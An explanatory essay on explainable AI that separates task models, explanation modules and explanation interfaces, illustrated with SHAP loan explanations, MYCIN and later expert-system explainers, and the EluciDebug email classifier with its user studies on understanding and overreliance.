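# Explanation modules and explanation interfaces as separate parts of an explainable AI system

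## The parts of an explainable system

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is research that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who use them or are affected by the results. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities* (Chromik, 2021) traces the effort back to the rule-based expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s. Interest grew again once machine learning produced models that learn implicit rules from data in a form people cannot easily read. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) defines an explainable system as a "self-explanatory intelligent system" that describes the reasoning behind its decisions. Such a system usually divides the work of explaining among several parts, and each can fail while the others work.

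Suppose a loan officer receives a computer's recommendation with every application. The *task model* makes the prediction, recommendation or decision. From the applicant's details, it might compute a 75% risk of default and recommend refusal. The *explanation module* computes the content of an explanation, such as how many of those percentage points come from each detail. The *explanation interface* selects from that content, shows it on the officer's screen and lets her question it or act on it, perhaps by changing one detail to see whether the recommendation changes.

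Chromik, in *Making SHAP Rap*, built a prototype along these lines for private lenders on a fictional lending platform. His task model was an XGBoost classifier, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, in this case 100. He worked from a data set of 614 loan requests, and the model's accuracy was 0.83. The module was SHAP, a widely used method that borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint result among the players. SHAP starts from the model's average prediction and splits the difference between that average and the prediction at hand:

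prediction = average prediction + sum of the contributions of all features

If the average risk is 50% and this applicant's risk is 75%, the contributions must add up to 25 percentage points. For example, they might be +20 for a negative item on the credit report, +10 for self-employment and −5 for the location of the property. Chromik's interface, SHAPRap, colored each cell of a spreadsheet red or green according to these contributions. Box plots beside the spreadsheet showed how the same feature values had contributed in other cases, and a short sentence in plain English appeared when the user moved the mouse over a cell.

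SHAP gives contributions in the same format for any model, so a bank could replace the model and keep the screen. Developers can also vary the explanation method or the interface. *IXAII* (Speckmann, Nadj and Janiesch, 2025) presents one interactive interface for four explanation methods. *From Philosophy to Interfaces* (2021) describes a credit approval system with a single explanation method and compares a static presentation of its output with an interactive one.

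Each part also has its own standard of quality. Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction*, take three such standards from earlier work by Murdoch and colleagues. Predictive accuracy concerns the task model: how well has it captured the relationships in the data? Descriptive accuracy concerns the module, and asks how accurately the explanation describes the model's behavior. Relevancy concerns the interface and depends on whether a particular audience gains any insight from what it sees. (DARPA, the US military's research agency, drew only two boxes, an "explainable model" that covers task model and module together, and an interface.)

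### Where the division blurs

A decision tree hardly needs an explanation module. It is a series of questions, such as whether the credit report contains a default or whether the applicant has held a job for two years. The answers form a path to "approve" or "refuse", and that path is both the computation and its explanation. A neural network computes its output through layers of arithmetic on learned numbers, often millions of them, and none of those numbers can be read as a reason. Developers therefore usually add a module that produces a *post hoc explanation*, which is computed after the decision. The module often treats the task model as a black box, altering the inputs and recording how the output changes.

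Most real systems fall between these cases. In *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine*, Rizzo, Veneri and colleagues (2022) describe a gradient, rather than a hard line, between models that are interpretable in themselves and models that need explaining afterwards. A model's place on it depends on how much complexity a user can handle. Chromik's loan model, for example, consists entirely of decision trees, but he treats it as a black box because nobody can follow 100 of them at once.

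A decision tree can also serve as the explanation module for another model. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) lists trees that approximate a more complex model's behavior among the standard techniques. Users can read such a tree easily, but its rules are the tree's own rather than the original model's. A separate module can also use the task model's internal structure. Chromik contrasts two versions of SHAP. KernelSHAP works on any model but needs a lot of computation, while TreeSHAP is faster because it exploits the structure of tree-based models, and works only on them.

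Part of the explanation lies outside the software. Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, which a method extracts from the model, and interpretation, which is the meaning someone gives the evidence. In the loan case, the "+20" beside the credit report is evidence. "The model counted the old default heavily against him" is a fair interpretation of it. "He would get the loan if the default were removed" is another interpretation, but the number alone does not support it.

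### Understanding a system and relying on it

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation matches what the task model actually computed. If the model relied on the applicant's postcode but the explanation cites his income, the explanation is unfaithful, however sensible it sounds. Rizzo and colleagues distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces the user. Even an explanation with no content can be convincing. Chromik and Butz cite an experiment in which such "placebic" explanations gave users a sense of understanding.

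A user's *mental model* is her picture of how the system works and behaves, built from explanations and experience. One test of it is *simulatability*, or how well a person can predict the system's output on a new case. Chromik ran such a test on SHAPRap. Sixteen participants explored the interface for 10 to 15 minutes, rated their own understanding and then tried to predict the model's output for six loan requests. Six of them did worse than random guessing. Eleven had said that they understood at least which features mattered most, but only six of those eleven beat random guessing. The study was small and had no comparison group, so the results don't show whether SHAP, the screen or the short practice time caused the poor predictions. They are still a reason to distrust users' own reports of having understood.

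*Failure prediction* is a person's ability to tell that the system is wrong, either in advance or on seeing its output. It requires more than simulatability. Chromik recounts a well-known demonstration in which researchers trained a model to tell dogs from wolves, and their explanation method revealed that the model relied on snow in the background. Someone who learns this can predict that the model will label a husky photographed in snow as a wolf, and she knows the label is wrong because she can recognize a husky. A loan officer who has learned that the model refuses everyone with a negative credit item can predict a refusal just as easily, but she can't tell from this whether the applicant would have defaulted. To judge the model wrong, she needs some knowledge of her own, for instance that the item is a clerical error.

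All this matters because of what people then do with the output. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the system's output when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. *Overreliance* means accepting the output when it is wrong. Two rates capture the difference:

- agreement when the system is right: the share of its right outputs that the user accepts;
- override when the system is wrong: the share of its wrong outputs that the user rejects.

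The agreement and override rates mean little alone. A user who accepts everything scores 100% on agreement and 0% on override, and a user who rejects everything scores the reverse. An explanation that only makes people more trusting will raise agreement and lower override, and a researcher who reports only average trust will miss the harm from fewer overrides.

### From module to interface to user

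For a user to anticipate a failure, three conditions must be met in order. First, the module's explanations must differ between right and wrong outputs. If they don't, no screen design can help. The interface must then show that difference in a form the officer can use, before she signs the refusal. Finally, she must draw the right inference from it.

SHAPRap has a possible signal of this kind. When a feature's contribution lay far outside its usual range, the interface marked it with an orange circle as a warning not to generalize from that case to the model's typical behavior. The cutoff was the standard box-plot rule for outliers, 1.5 times the interquartile range. An unusual contribution may be correct for an unusual applicant, and the quiz did not test whether the circles appeared more often on wrong predictions.

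Problems can also arise at the interface. Bove (2023) lists missing context, unguided exploration and too much information among the problems that spoil explanations for non-experts. *Towards Responsible AI* (2022) presents a screen for examining the fairness of loan decisions. In the workshops behind it, loan officers struggled with machine learning terms, and the designers added detailed explanations of them. The thesis *C-XAI* uses the term "trust calibration risk" for any limitation of an interface that may keep users from adjusting their trust to what the system deserves.

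An example with invented figures shows how much each link contributes. Suppose a task model makes 100 predictions, of which 80 are right. The explanation module puts a warning sign in its explanations of 15 of the 20 wrong predictions and, as false alarms, 8 of the 80 right ones. The user rejects every prediction that shows the sign and answers those cases herself, getting 60% of them right. She accepts all the other predictions.

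With a full display, she rejects 23 predictions, answers those cases herself and gets 13.8 right on average. Of the 77 predictions she accepts, 72 are right, so the total is 85.8. Now suppose the display has room for only the top few reasons, so she sees the sign in just 6 errors and 4 successes. She answers those 10 cases herself and gets 6 right, and 76 of the predictions she accepts are right, for a total of 82. With no explanation, she accepts every prediction and the total is 80.

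| Display (invented figures) | Errors showing the sign | Successes showing the sign | Right answers out of 100 | Agreement when the system is right | Override when the system is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 85.8 | 90% | 75% |
| Partial | 6 of 20 | 4 of 80 | 82 | 95% | 30% |
| No explanation | none | none | 80 | 100% | 0% |

(The table counts every rejection as an override, even if the user then arrives at the model's answer by herself.)

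The module does the same work under the full and the partial display, so the interface alone accounts for the missing 3.8 answers. The user gets 60% of the cases that show the sign right. Each model error that shows it therefore gains 0.6 of a right answer on average, and each model success that shows it loses 0.4. The full display gains 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 8, or 5.8. A user who is right only 60% of the time can improve on a model that is right 80% of the time because she steps in where the model is weak.

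The same formula shows the effect of a bad module. If the sign appeared in half of all explanations, whether or not the prediction was right, it would mark 10 errors and 40 successes, and the user would finish with 70 right answers, fewer than with no explanation. A wrong inference by the user can lower the score even further. A user who took the sign for a mark of thoroughness, accepted the 23 predictions that carried it and answered the other 77 alone would get about 54 right.

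The 60% accuracy that the example assumes for the user may be too high, because cases that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. The model is right on 8 of the 23 predictions with the sign, or about 35%. If the user's own accuracy on those cases is below 35%, she does better to ignore the warning.

### Explanatory and exploratory interfaces

Chromik and Butz reviewed 91 publications on how people interact with explainable systems and defined the explanation user interface as "the sum of outputs of an XAI system that the user can directly interact ...". The interface may draw on the task model itself or on one or more explanation methods. Cappuccio and colleagues still used this definition in their 2025 review. The definition covers charts, chat windows and spoken sentences, but excludes anything the module computes that is never made available to the user. In the worked example,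 the signs left out of the partial display are therefore not part of the interface.

Following the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, Chromik and Butz distinguish two modes. An *explanatory* interface conveys one fixed message, such as a letter that gives an applicant the main reasons for a refusal. An *exploratory* interface lets the user probe the model's behavior, for example by moving a slider for the size of the loan and watching the predicted risk change. They add that exploration works best when users can change the inputs. In his lecture slides *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman uses a mortgage to contrast the two modes, comparing a report after the decision with a "prospective" interface that aims to prevent confusion and surprise. On the podcast *Experiencing Data*, he said he had seen few successes with post hoc explanations and had taken a long time to find even one good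 interface for them. He prefers to lead people through a decision step by step, as an online checkout does, so they can go back and change things and never need to ask what happened.

The mode of explanation affects whether users learn of a problem. Everyone who reads a fixed message sees its warning, but the message contains only what its designer thought to include. An exploratory screen can reveal problems the designer didn't foresee, if the user has time and looks in the right place. Chromik and Butz describe an interface to a university admission model that let users change an applicant's details and see how the prediction changed. The interface improved users' comprehension but took more of their time.

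More recent evidence makes the benefit of interactive interfaces look less certain. In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control* (2026), Kölmel, Becker and colleagues point out that interactive interfaces often give users more information than the static ones in the same experiment, which makes the effects of information and control hard to separate. They gave 64 non-experts counterfactual explanations, which show the smallest change to a case that would reverse the model's decision, and kept the information equivalent across three groups. One group had fixed settings for generating the explanations, one had settings that the system varied at random, and one chose its own settings. Objective understanding did not differ between the groups. Participants who chose their own settings reported the most mental demand and frustration, while those with fixed settings rated their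 own understanding highest. All three groups could generate new explanations as often as they liked, so the experiment compares degrees of control and provides little evidence about a single fixed message. The participants also made no decisions with the model's help, so the experiment did not test how extra control affects overreliance.

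## Expert systems and their explanation programs

An expert system applies rules that its builders have collected from human specialists. A Stanford group built MYCIN, an expert system for infectious diseases, in the 1970s. It asked a doctor questions about a patient, tried to identify the bacteria causing the infection and recommended drugs. The doctor could type WHY before answering a question, and the program displayed the reason for the question.

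*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes a rule-based system as a set of rules, a database of facts and deductions, and an interpreter that applies the rules. Together these make up the task model. MYCIN's builders added an "explanation capability" that served as both the explanation module and the explanation interface. It found the content of an answer, put it into English and handled the doctor's next question.

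### How MYCIN answered "why" and "how"

MYCIN worked backward from goals. To identify an organism, the interpreter looked up every rule with a conclusion about identity and checked its conditions. An unknown condition became a new goal, which the program settled by trying further rules or asking the doctor. Along the way it built a "history tree", a record of each goal, the rules it tried and whether they succeeded.

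In a consultation that Scott and colleagues reproduce, the fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. It comes from Rule 37, which runs roughly as follows:

> IF the organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain),
> and it is rod-shaped,
> and it is facultative (it can grow with or without oxygen),
> and the patient did not catch the infection in hospital,
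> THEN there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of bacteria, and weak evidence (0.1) that it is *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

The numbers are certainty factors. Each one expresses how strongly to believe the conclusion if all the conditions definitely hold.

When the doctor types WHY, the program restates her question in full to show how it has interpreted the word, then explains that the information will help determine the organism's category. It then displays Rule 37 in two parts, first the three conditions it has already established and then the one it has not. If she types WHY again, the program explains the next level of its reasoning, which is that Rule 3 uses the category to find the organism's identity.

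HOW traces the reasoning in the other direction. When she asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, it cites Rule 27, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When she asks how it established the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question she answered.

Each WHY question moved one step up the history tree, and each HOW question moved one step down. The program produced its English almost as mechanically. MYCIN's builders composed all the rules from 60 basic functions and wrote a template for each function, so the program could translate any rule, including rules added later. A second part of the explainer handled typed questions, using a dictionary of about 1,400 words and about 50 sentence patterns. It could also explain why MYCIN had *not* reached a conclusion, by reporting what had stopped the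 relevant rules from applying.

Some of these answers gave a doctor useful information for judging the advice. When a doctor asked how it had identified an organism as *E. coli*, the program listed three rules, which had raised the certainty to 0.47, then 0.55, then 0.74. Below them it listed the doctor's earlier answer suggesting *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3. Without that line, she might have taken the result as independent confirmation of her hunch.

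These explanations were faithful almost by construction, because they came from the rules that had run and the record of running them. The one weakness was that the explainer did not read the interpreter's code. Programmers had written their knowledge of how the interpreter worked into the routines that answered each type of question, so anyone who changed the interpreter had to remember to update those routines too.

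### What the rules left out

The trace proved much less useful for teaching. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes his attempt to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a program called GUIDON. He was surprised by how little the explanation facility could do for a student. (In later notes, Clancey recalled that his interest in 1975 was in the medicine and logic behind the rules, and that criticizing MYCIN was not on his mind.)

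One of MYCIN's rules is not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN needed only the age limit to prescribe correctly, so the rule left out the medical reason, and a student who asked for it could get only the rule again. Clancey calls the missing medical reasons "support" knowledge.

The rules also didn't state the program's strategy. MYCIN's interpreter tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, so if a doctor wanted to know why it asked about alcoholism before burns, often the only true answer was that someone had entered one rule before the other. The order of conditions within a rule, however, could matter a great deal. One rule checked that the infection was meningitis, then that the meningitis was bacterial, and only then whether the patient was on steroids. This order followed a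 sensible plan of moving from broad categories to narrow ones, but the plan was not written anywhere in the system. Another rule required that the patient was over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition was meant to spare the doctor a question about a child's drinking, but in a printout it looked like medical evidence. The knowledge base lacked even basic relations between concepts, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

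Clancey rebuilt the rules as a new system, NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately in general "meta-rules". One meta-rule was to pursue a disease's unusual causes if it had any. A separate hierarchy of diseases and findings specified which causes counted as unusual. The same meta-rule could then guide the diagnosis of many diseases, and an explanation program could present it as a principle. The work took many hours with the people who had originally written the rules, because it was often impossible to work out a condition's purpose from the rule alone.

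The missing reasons matter for catching wrong advice as well as for teaching. Clancey points out that someone who knows the basis of a rule also knows when to break it. If tetracycline is the drug that will cure a young child's dangerous infection, stained teeth may be acceptable. He also recalls an outbreak of a fungal meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where the fungus normally occurs. Unusual winds had carried it to them. A specialist could fit this into her understanding of how the disease spreads, but MYCIN could not diagnose it with its rules. A doctor who read the trace in such a case would see every rule applied correctly and no sign that the advice was wrong.

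Supplying the reasons for a rule is hard. Physicians often couldn't justify rules they followed themselves when Clancey's group asked them to. A causal explanation also has no natural stopping point. Explaining the tetracycline rule, for example, leads from teeth to bone growth to chemical bonding, so someone has to decide how much of the explanation a given reader needs.

### Recording the reasons as the program is written

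Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares an expert system to a cake recipe, which a cook can follow without knowing what the baking powder is for. The recipe's author knew, and Swartout set out to record this kind of knowledge when a designer uses it.

His test case was a program that advised doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The existing version generated explanations by translating its code into English. If a doctor asked why it needed the blood calcium level, the answer was that it was checking sensitivity due to calcium, which was part of checking sensitivities, which was part of beginning therapy. Other explanations were cluttered with bookkeeping steps, such as adding an item to a list of reasons for reducing the dose.

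Swartout had a second program, the Writer, write the adviser. The Writer began with the goal "administer digitalis" and broke it down into smaller and smaller goals until it reached basic operations such as multiplication. It drew on two stores of knowledge:

- a *domain model* of medical facts, for instance that high calcium and low potassium both make it easier for other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker, that digitalis does the same, and that the result can be a dangerous disturbance called ventricular fibrillation;
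- a set of *domain principles* about what to do, for instance that if some finding adds to a danger that the drug also causes, the program should check for the finding and reduce the dose when it is present.

When the Writer applied that principle to the facts about the heart, it found matches that included high calcium and low potassium, wrote a separate check for each, and recorded every match. If a doctor later asks why the program wants her patient's potassium level, the explainer looks up the match behind that step and puts it into English. She learns that low potassium and digitalis contribute to the same danger and that the program will therefore reduce the dose. If she then asks about calcium, she gets a shorter answer that refers back to potassium.

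In one of Swartout's examples, the finished adviser finds that the patient's calcium is above the threshold and multiplies the dose, 0.25, by 0.8 to get 0.20. The adviser does not reason about fibrillation when it runs. The justification describes how the Writer produced this step, and it is accurate because the Writer did use the facts it cites. A trace of the run would be just as accurate, but it would contain only the comparison and the multiplication.

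XPLAIN also began to separate the system's stored knowledge from what it showed users. Designers could label a step with a "viewpoint", for example to mark it as being of interest only to programmers, and the explainer then left that step out of explanations for doctors.

Swartout expected that justifications would help users notice when a system is "being pushed beyond the bounds of its expertise". However, the one error he reports was found by the designers as they wrote down the reasons behind the system's advice, not by a doctor reading an explanation. The old adviser treated myxedema, a thyroid disease, as a condition that makes the heart more sensitive to digitalis. In XPLAIN, myxedema did not fit the principle for combining such conditions, so the designers went back to the medical literature. They found that myxedema slows the removal of the drug through the kidneys, which calls for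 a different correction.

### A planner that composes the answers

William Swartout, Cécile Paris and Johanna Moore developed the idea further in a larger project, the Explainable Expert Systems framework, which they described in a 1991 article. Paris's *Explainable Expert Systems* sets out its design. A program writer still derived the expert system from general principles and recorded each step as a "design history". The important addition was a *text planner*, a separate program that decided what to tell the user and how.

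Paris gives the example of an adviser that suggests improvements to Lisp programs. A user asks for code that is easier to maintain, and the adviser recommends replacing the command `setq` with `setf`, which also stores a value. The user asks why and learns that the adviser is applying changes that improve maintainability and that this is one of them.

The user then asks "Why?" again. Most people would mean why this particular change improves maintainability, and the text planner interprets the question that way because it has kept a record of its last answer. MYCIN would have moved up to the next goal and explained why it was trying to improve maintainability at all. The planner instead explains that `setf` works on any "generalized variable" and `setq` only on simple ones. The user asks what a generalized variable is, gets a definition and types "Huh?". The planner checks its record, finds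 that the failed answer was a definition and tries examples instead.

The planner starts from a communicative goal, such as getting the user to accept a recommendation. It searches a library for a strategy that serves the goal and suits this user, then breaks the strategy into smaller goals until each is a single statement. When the user first asked "why", the design history contained six goals that the recommendation served, from applying this one change to improving the program. The planner looked for goals that the user shared. She had asked for maintainability, so it chose that goal over the more general one. The planner also recorded any assumptions it made while composing a response (Moore and Swartout, 1989, *A Reactive Approach to Explanation*).

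In this framework the explanation interface became a component with knowledge of its own. Other groups could take it out and use it elsewhere. Paris reports that the German research center DFKI based a planner for multimedia presentations on it, and that Moore used it in several tutoring systems at the University of Pittsburgh. (A modular explainer for military simulators later adopted a similar separation.)

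Paris also claims that the explanations are "guaranteed to be accurate", because the planner always generates them from the knowledge that the expert system uses. This is a strong argument for faithfulness, but it doesn't ensure that the underlying knowledge is true or that the planner has selected the facts a user would need in order to object. Paris acknowledges that some programmers will disagree that `setf` makes code easier to maintain, and replies that they most need to see the rationale. A user who reads that the recommendation rests entirely on `setf` being more general can reject the recommendation if she thinks generality is no advantage.

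### Reconstructive explanation

All these explainers drew on what the program had done or on how someone had built it. *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992) made explanation less dependent on either. In Wick and Thompson's view, explanations that are little more than a trace suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than the people who use it, and a good explanation for users reorganizes the reasoning and adds information. They therefore treated explanation as a problem to solve in its own right, an idea already in the subtitle of their earlier paper, *Reconstructive Explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1989). In their approach, a second expert system, which has its own knowledge and can solve the original problem, builds a *line of explanation* to the conclusion. This line need not follow the first system's *line of reasoning*.

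MYCIN shows the appeal of constructing an explanation separately from the reasoning it explains. MYCIN reasoned by going exhaustively through its rules, partly in the order in which people had typed them in, and few doctors would want to hear that replayed. Clancey had already written a small demonstration program that explained MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis in terms MYCIN never used. For the rule that links alcoholism to one type of meningitis, the program explained that alcoholics may breathe in secretions, which lets bacteria pass from the mouth and throat to the lungs. Clancey also observed that experts diagnose ordinary cases from loose associations between findings and diseases, and use a causal argument only afterward to confirm that everything fits. An expert's explanation to a colleague is therefore often a reconstruction too.

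In *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, Kühn and Birk (1993) also applied this approach to plans for machining parts on a lathe. Their explainer did not rely on the planning system's own trace.

A clear explanation may misstate what the system did. Suppose a typing error in one rule makes MYCIN conclude *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.9 for anyone with burns. A patient with meningitis has burns and takes steroids. The genuine steroid rule supports *E. coli* with a certainty of only 0.4, so most of the program's certainty comes from the error. A trace would show the doctor the faulty rule, and she might well find it absurd. A reconstructive explainer could instead give her the explanation that steroids weaken the immune system and let bacteria that normally live in the body cause an infection. This explanation is medically sound and easy to follow, but it would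 hide the mistake. She might then choose drugs that leave other likely bacteria untreated.

Wick and Thompson's division of audiences is a partial answer. If the trace is meant for engineers, they can still use it to find the faulty rule, while the doctor gets an account in terms she understands. This works if she only wants to understand the diagnosis. But when she has to decide whether to act on it, she is checking the system herself and needs some of what the engineer needs.

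A separate explainer could also serve as a check. Because it can solve the problem on its own, it may find no acceptable route to the first system's conclusion, and a doctor could treat that failure as a second opinion against that conclusion. This would work only if the designers let the explainer report that it had found no good explanation. An explainer that must always produce a convincing explanation would be worse than none when the advice is wrong. The problem has since returned with language models, which can produce fluent explanations that do not match what they computed.

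### What anyone tested

In the spring of 1979, Swartout ran informal trials to learn what people ask, the closest thing to a user study in this work. Medical students and fellows used the old digitalis adviser and asked questions aloud, and Swartout answered them himself. He recorded the sessions but did not formally analyze them. The transcripts suggested three main types of question, including questions about the program's methods and about the reasons for its actions. XPLAIN could handle both of these.

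The remaining type concerned the meaning of the program's questions. One participant had a patient whose kidneys worked abnormally but steadily, and did not know how to answer when the program asked whether renal function was "stable". XPLAIN did not address this kind of confusion, although it can easily lead to bad advice. A doctor who misunderstands a question enters incorrect information, and every later step follows logically from it. MYCIN's "You said so" would at least have pointed the doctor back to the answer she had entered.

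The evidence for the other programs shows that they could produce the answers their designers wanted, but none of it measures whether a user could tell good advice from bad. Scott and colleagues present sample consultations. Clancey bases his conclusions on a close reading of the rules and on the difficulties he met in building GUIDON. Paris lists demonstration-size systems, including prototypes for diagnosing computer networks and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care, and notes the interest of other research groups.

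The researchers could have tested this directly with the technology of the time. They could have given doctors a mixture of sound and faulty recommendations, each with a trace, a medical justification or no explanation, and counted how often the doctors accepted each kind. The Bay Area meningitis cases would have made good test items, because a doctor reading a trace and a doctor reading a causal account have very different chances of noticing that the rules no longer apply.

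## EluciDebug, an interface for correcting a text classifier

EluciDebug is a prototype email program that sorts messages into folders by topic, shows the user how it chose each folder and lets her change how much each word counts. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) describes the program and reports a controlled user study, which the expert systems never had. DARPA later used this work as its example of an explanation interface. The overview *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) calls explanatory debugging the first framework to make explicit use of explanations in interactive machine learning, where a user trains a model by repeatedly correcting it.

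Kulesza and colleagues imagine an engineer, Alice, who wants her colleague Bob's emails in the "sports" folder if they mention hockey and in the "project" folder if they concern work. She could teach an ordinary program by labeling messages, that is, moving them to the right folders. But a label doesn't include the reason for her choice, so if she files Bob's hockey email under sports, the program may learn that Bob's name is what matters. The hockey season may be over before she has labeled enough messages to correct this. EluciDebug lets her directly correct the reasons the program uses to classify messages.

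### How the classifier weighs words

EluciDebug's task model is a naive Bayes classifier. It learns from labeled messages how often each word occurs in each topic. It is called "naive" because it treats each word as independent evidence. To classify a message, it starts with the ratio of the two folders' sizes and multiplies it by one ratio for each of the message's words that is in its vocabulary.

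Suppose the hockey and baseball folders are the same size and a message contains two known words. "Goalie" is three times as likely in hockey messages, and "pitcher" is four times as likely in baseball messages:

odds of hockey to baseball = 1 × 3 × 1/4 = 3/4

Odds of 3 to 4 for hockey are a probability of 3/7, or about 43%, so the classifier predicts baseball. If the hockey folder held twice as many messages, the odds would double to 6 to 4, and the probability of hockey would rise to 60%.

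A panel called "Why" displays this calculation. A word cloud at the top uses color to show which topic each word favors and size to show how strongly. "Pitcher" would appear in green for baseball, slightly larger than "goalie" in blue for hockey. A bar graph below compares the folder sizes, and the bottom of the panel shows how the words and folder sizes combine into the classifier's confidence.

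The user makes her corrections in another panel, "Important words", which has a pair of bars for every word the classifier knows. Dragging a bar changes a number in the classifier's formula. Naive Bayes normally adds one "virtual occurrence" to each word's count, so that a word missing from one topic doesn't force the result to zero. If "goalie" has occurred twice in hockey messages and never in baseball messages, the counts become 3 and 1, which gives the ratio of 3 (assuming equal word totals for the two topics). If the user drags the hockey bar up until the virtual occurrences rise from one to four, the counts become 6 and 1. The odds for the message are now 6 to 4, and it moves to hockey with a probability of about 60%. (The exact figure is a little lower, because a larger share for one hockey word leaves a smaller share for the others.)

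All other messages that contain "goalie" also shift toward hockey, so one correction can spare the user from labeling many messages. A careless correction can misfile many messages.

### Principles for explaining and correcting

Kulesza and colleagues tie the design to three principles for explanations and four for corrections.

| Principle | What it requires | Where it appears on the screen |
|---|---|---|
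| Sound | Everything in the explanation is true of the model | The word cloud and folder graph show the quantities the classifier multiplies |
| Complete | The explanation omits nothing important | "Important words" lists every word the classifier knows, and a column beside the messages gives its confidence in each prediction |
| Not overwhelming | The user can take it in | The classifier starts with only ten words |
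| Actionable | The user can correct the explanation itself | She adds, removes and drags words in "Important words" |
| Reversible | She can take back a harmful change | An undo button has no limit on the number of steps |
| Responsive to feedback | The system always honors her corrections | The program rescales her adjustments as the training set grows, so new labels don't dilute them |
| Changing in small steps | She can see the effect of each action | Green and red arrows mark rises and falls, and a gray background marks messages that have just switched topic |

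EluciDebug's designers also expected users to learn over many interactions. The "Why" panel suits this because it explains one selected message at a time, and the arrows show what each correction changed.

Completeness and brevity conflict in explanations of larger models. If a model uses 10,000 words, a designer could show only the ten most influential, but the explanation would be incomplete. Explaining a neural network as if it were a decision tree would make the explanation less sound. Kulesza and colleagues avoided both compromises by choosing a small task model. They decided that a user should have to deal with at most 50 words, found in offline tests that accuracy did not improve between 10 and 50, and started with ten. The explanation module had very little to compute because the ratios on the screen came directly from the classifier.

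### What the study found

The researchers recruited 77 people with little or no programming experience. Forty used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labeling messages. Both versions began with five labeled messages about hockey, five about baseball and 1,185 unlabeled ones. Participants had 30 minutes to make the classifier's predictions as accurate as possible.

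Afterward, participants answered a quiz about a classifier trained on three short messages about swimming and tennis. For each of 12 new messages, they predicted the topic the classifier would choose and gave the reason. A researcher who did not know each participant's group graded the reasons, with a maximum score of 24.

The study measured classifier accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1. The score combines precision (the share of messages placed in a folder that belong there) and recall (the share of messages belonging in a folder that the classifier placed there).

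| Average result | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-model score (out of 24) | 15.8 | 10.4 |
| – obvious words (out of 8) | 7.3 | 6.7 |
| – less obvious words (out of 8) | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| – folder sizes (out of 8) | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| Words added, removed or adjusted | 61 | none |
| F1 of the classifier they worked with | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 when retrained on all words, from labels alone | 0.87 | 0.94 |

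EluciDebug's users made fewer corrections, but each one improved the classifier about twice as much. On average, they removed 7.4 of the classifier's ten starting words. They also rated their version as more helpful, and the researchers found no sign that it felt like more work.

About three quarters of the gap in mental-model scores comes from less obvious words, which the classifier had learned to associate with a topic from its training messages even though they have no natural link to it. But the EluciDebug group could also see an "Important words" panel for the quiz classifier while answering. Their scores show that they could use the panel to explain a prediction, but they may not have remembered the information without it.

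The "Why" panel showed folder size soundly and completely for every message, but most participants still got every question about it wrong. Even with a model this small, displaying the information was not enough to make most participants understand it.

The researchers graded only the reasons participants gave in the quiz and discarded the topics they predicted, because they might have guessed them. The quiz therefore did not measure simulatability either. The study also did not test failure prediction. Participants could recognize an error without an explanation by opening a message and seeing whether it was about hockey, but they needed the explanation to fix the error.

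The last row of the table shows the drawback of the small vocabulary. After the experiment, Kulesza and colleagues retrained each person's classifier on every word in the messages that person had labeled, ignoring the word corrections. The labels-only group then had the best classifiers in the study. In 30 minutes, they had produced almost four times as many labels as the EluciDebug group, and a model with a large vocabulary could make better use of them than the ten-word model on the screen. This advantage depends on having plenty of messages to label. For the same number of corrections, the EluciDebug group's classifiers were always at least as good, so someone in Alice's position, with few emails from Bob, would do better to correct the words.

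### Explanations without a way to respond

EluciDebug's users had both explanations and word corrections, and the comparison group had neither, so the study can't separate their effects. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues varied them independently in *No Explainability without Accountability* (2020), using the same hockey and baseball messages. In each of two experiments, 180 people reviewed 20 predictions. Half the participants saw the three most influential words highlighted. Within each half, a third could give no feedback, a third corrected or confirmed the topic, and a third named the words that should count.

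With a weak classifier that was right about 76% of the time, being able to give feedback reduced frustration and increased trust. Explanations increased frustration and reduced trust, and people who saw explanations but could not respond had an especially bad experience. Kulesza and colleagues had predicted this, expecting that users would see what was wrong but have no way to fix it. People were less frustrated with a classifier that was about 95% accurate, but asking them to name important words without showing them an explanation lowered their trust.

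Lower trust may have been the right response to a classifier that misfiled about a quarter of its messages. The increase in trust from giving feedback is more worrying, because the researchers never applied the feedback. They had told participants that an update would follow, and people trusted the weak model more because of that promise. A correction tool could encourage overreliance if users assume that their corrections have worked.

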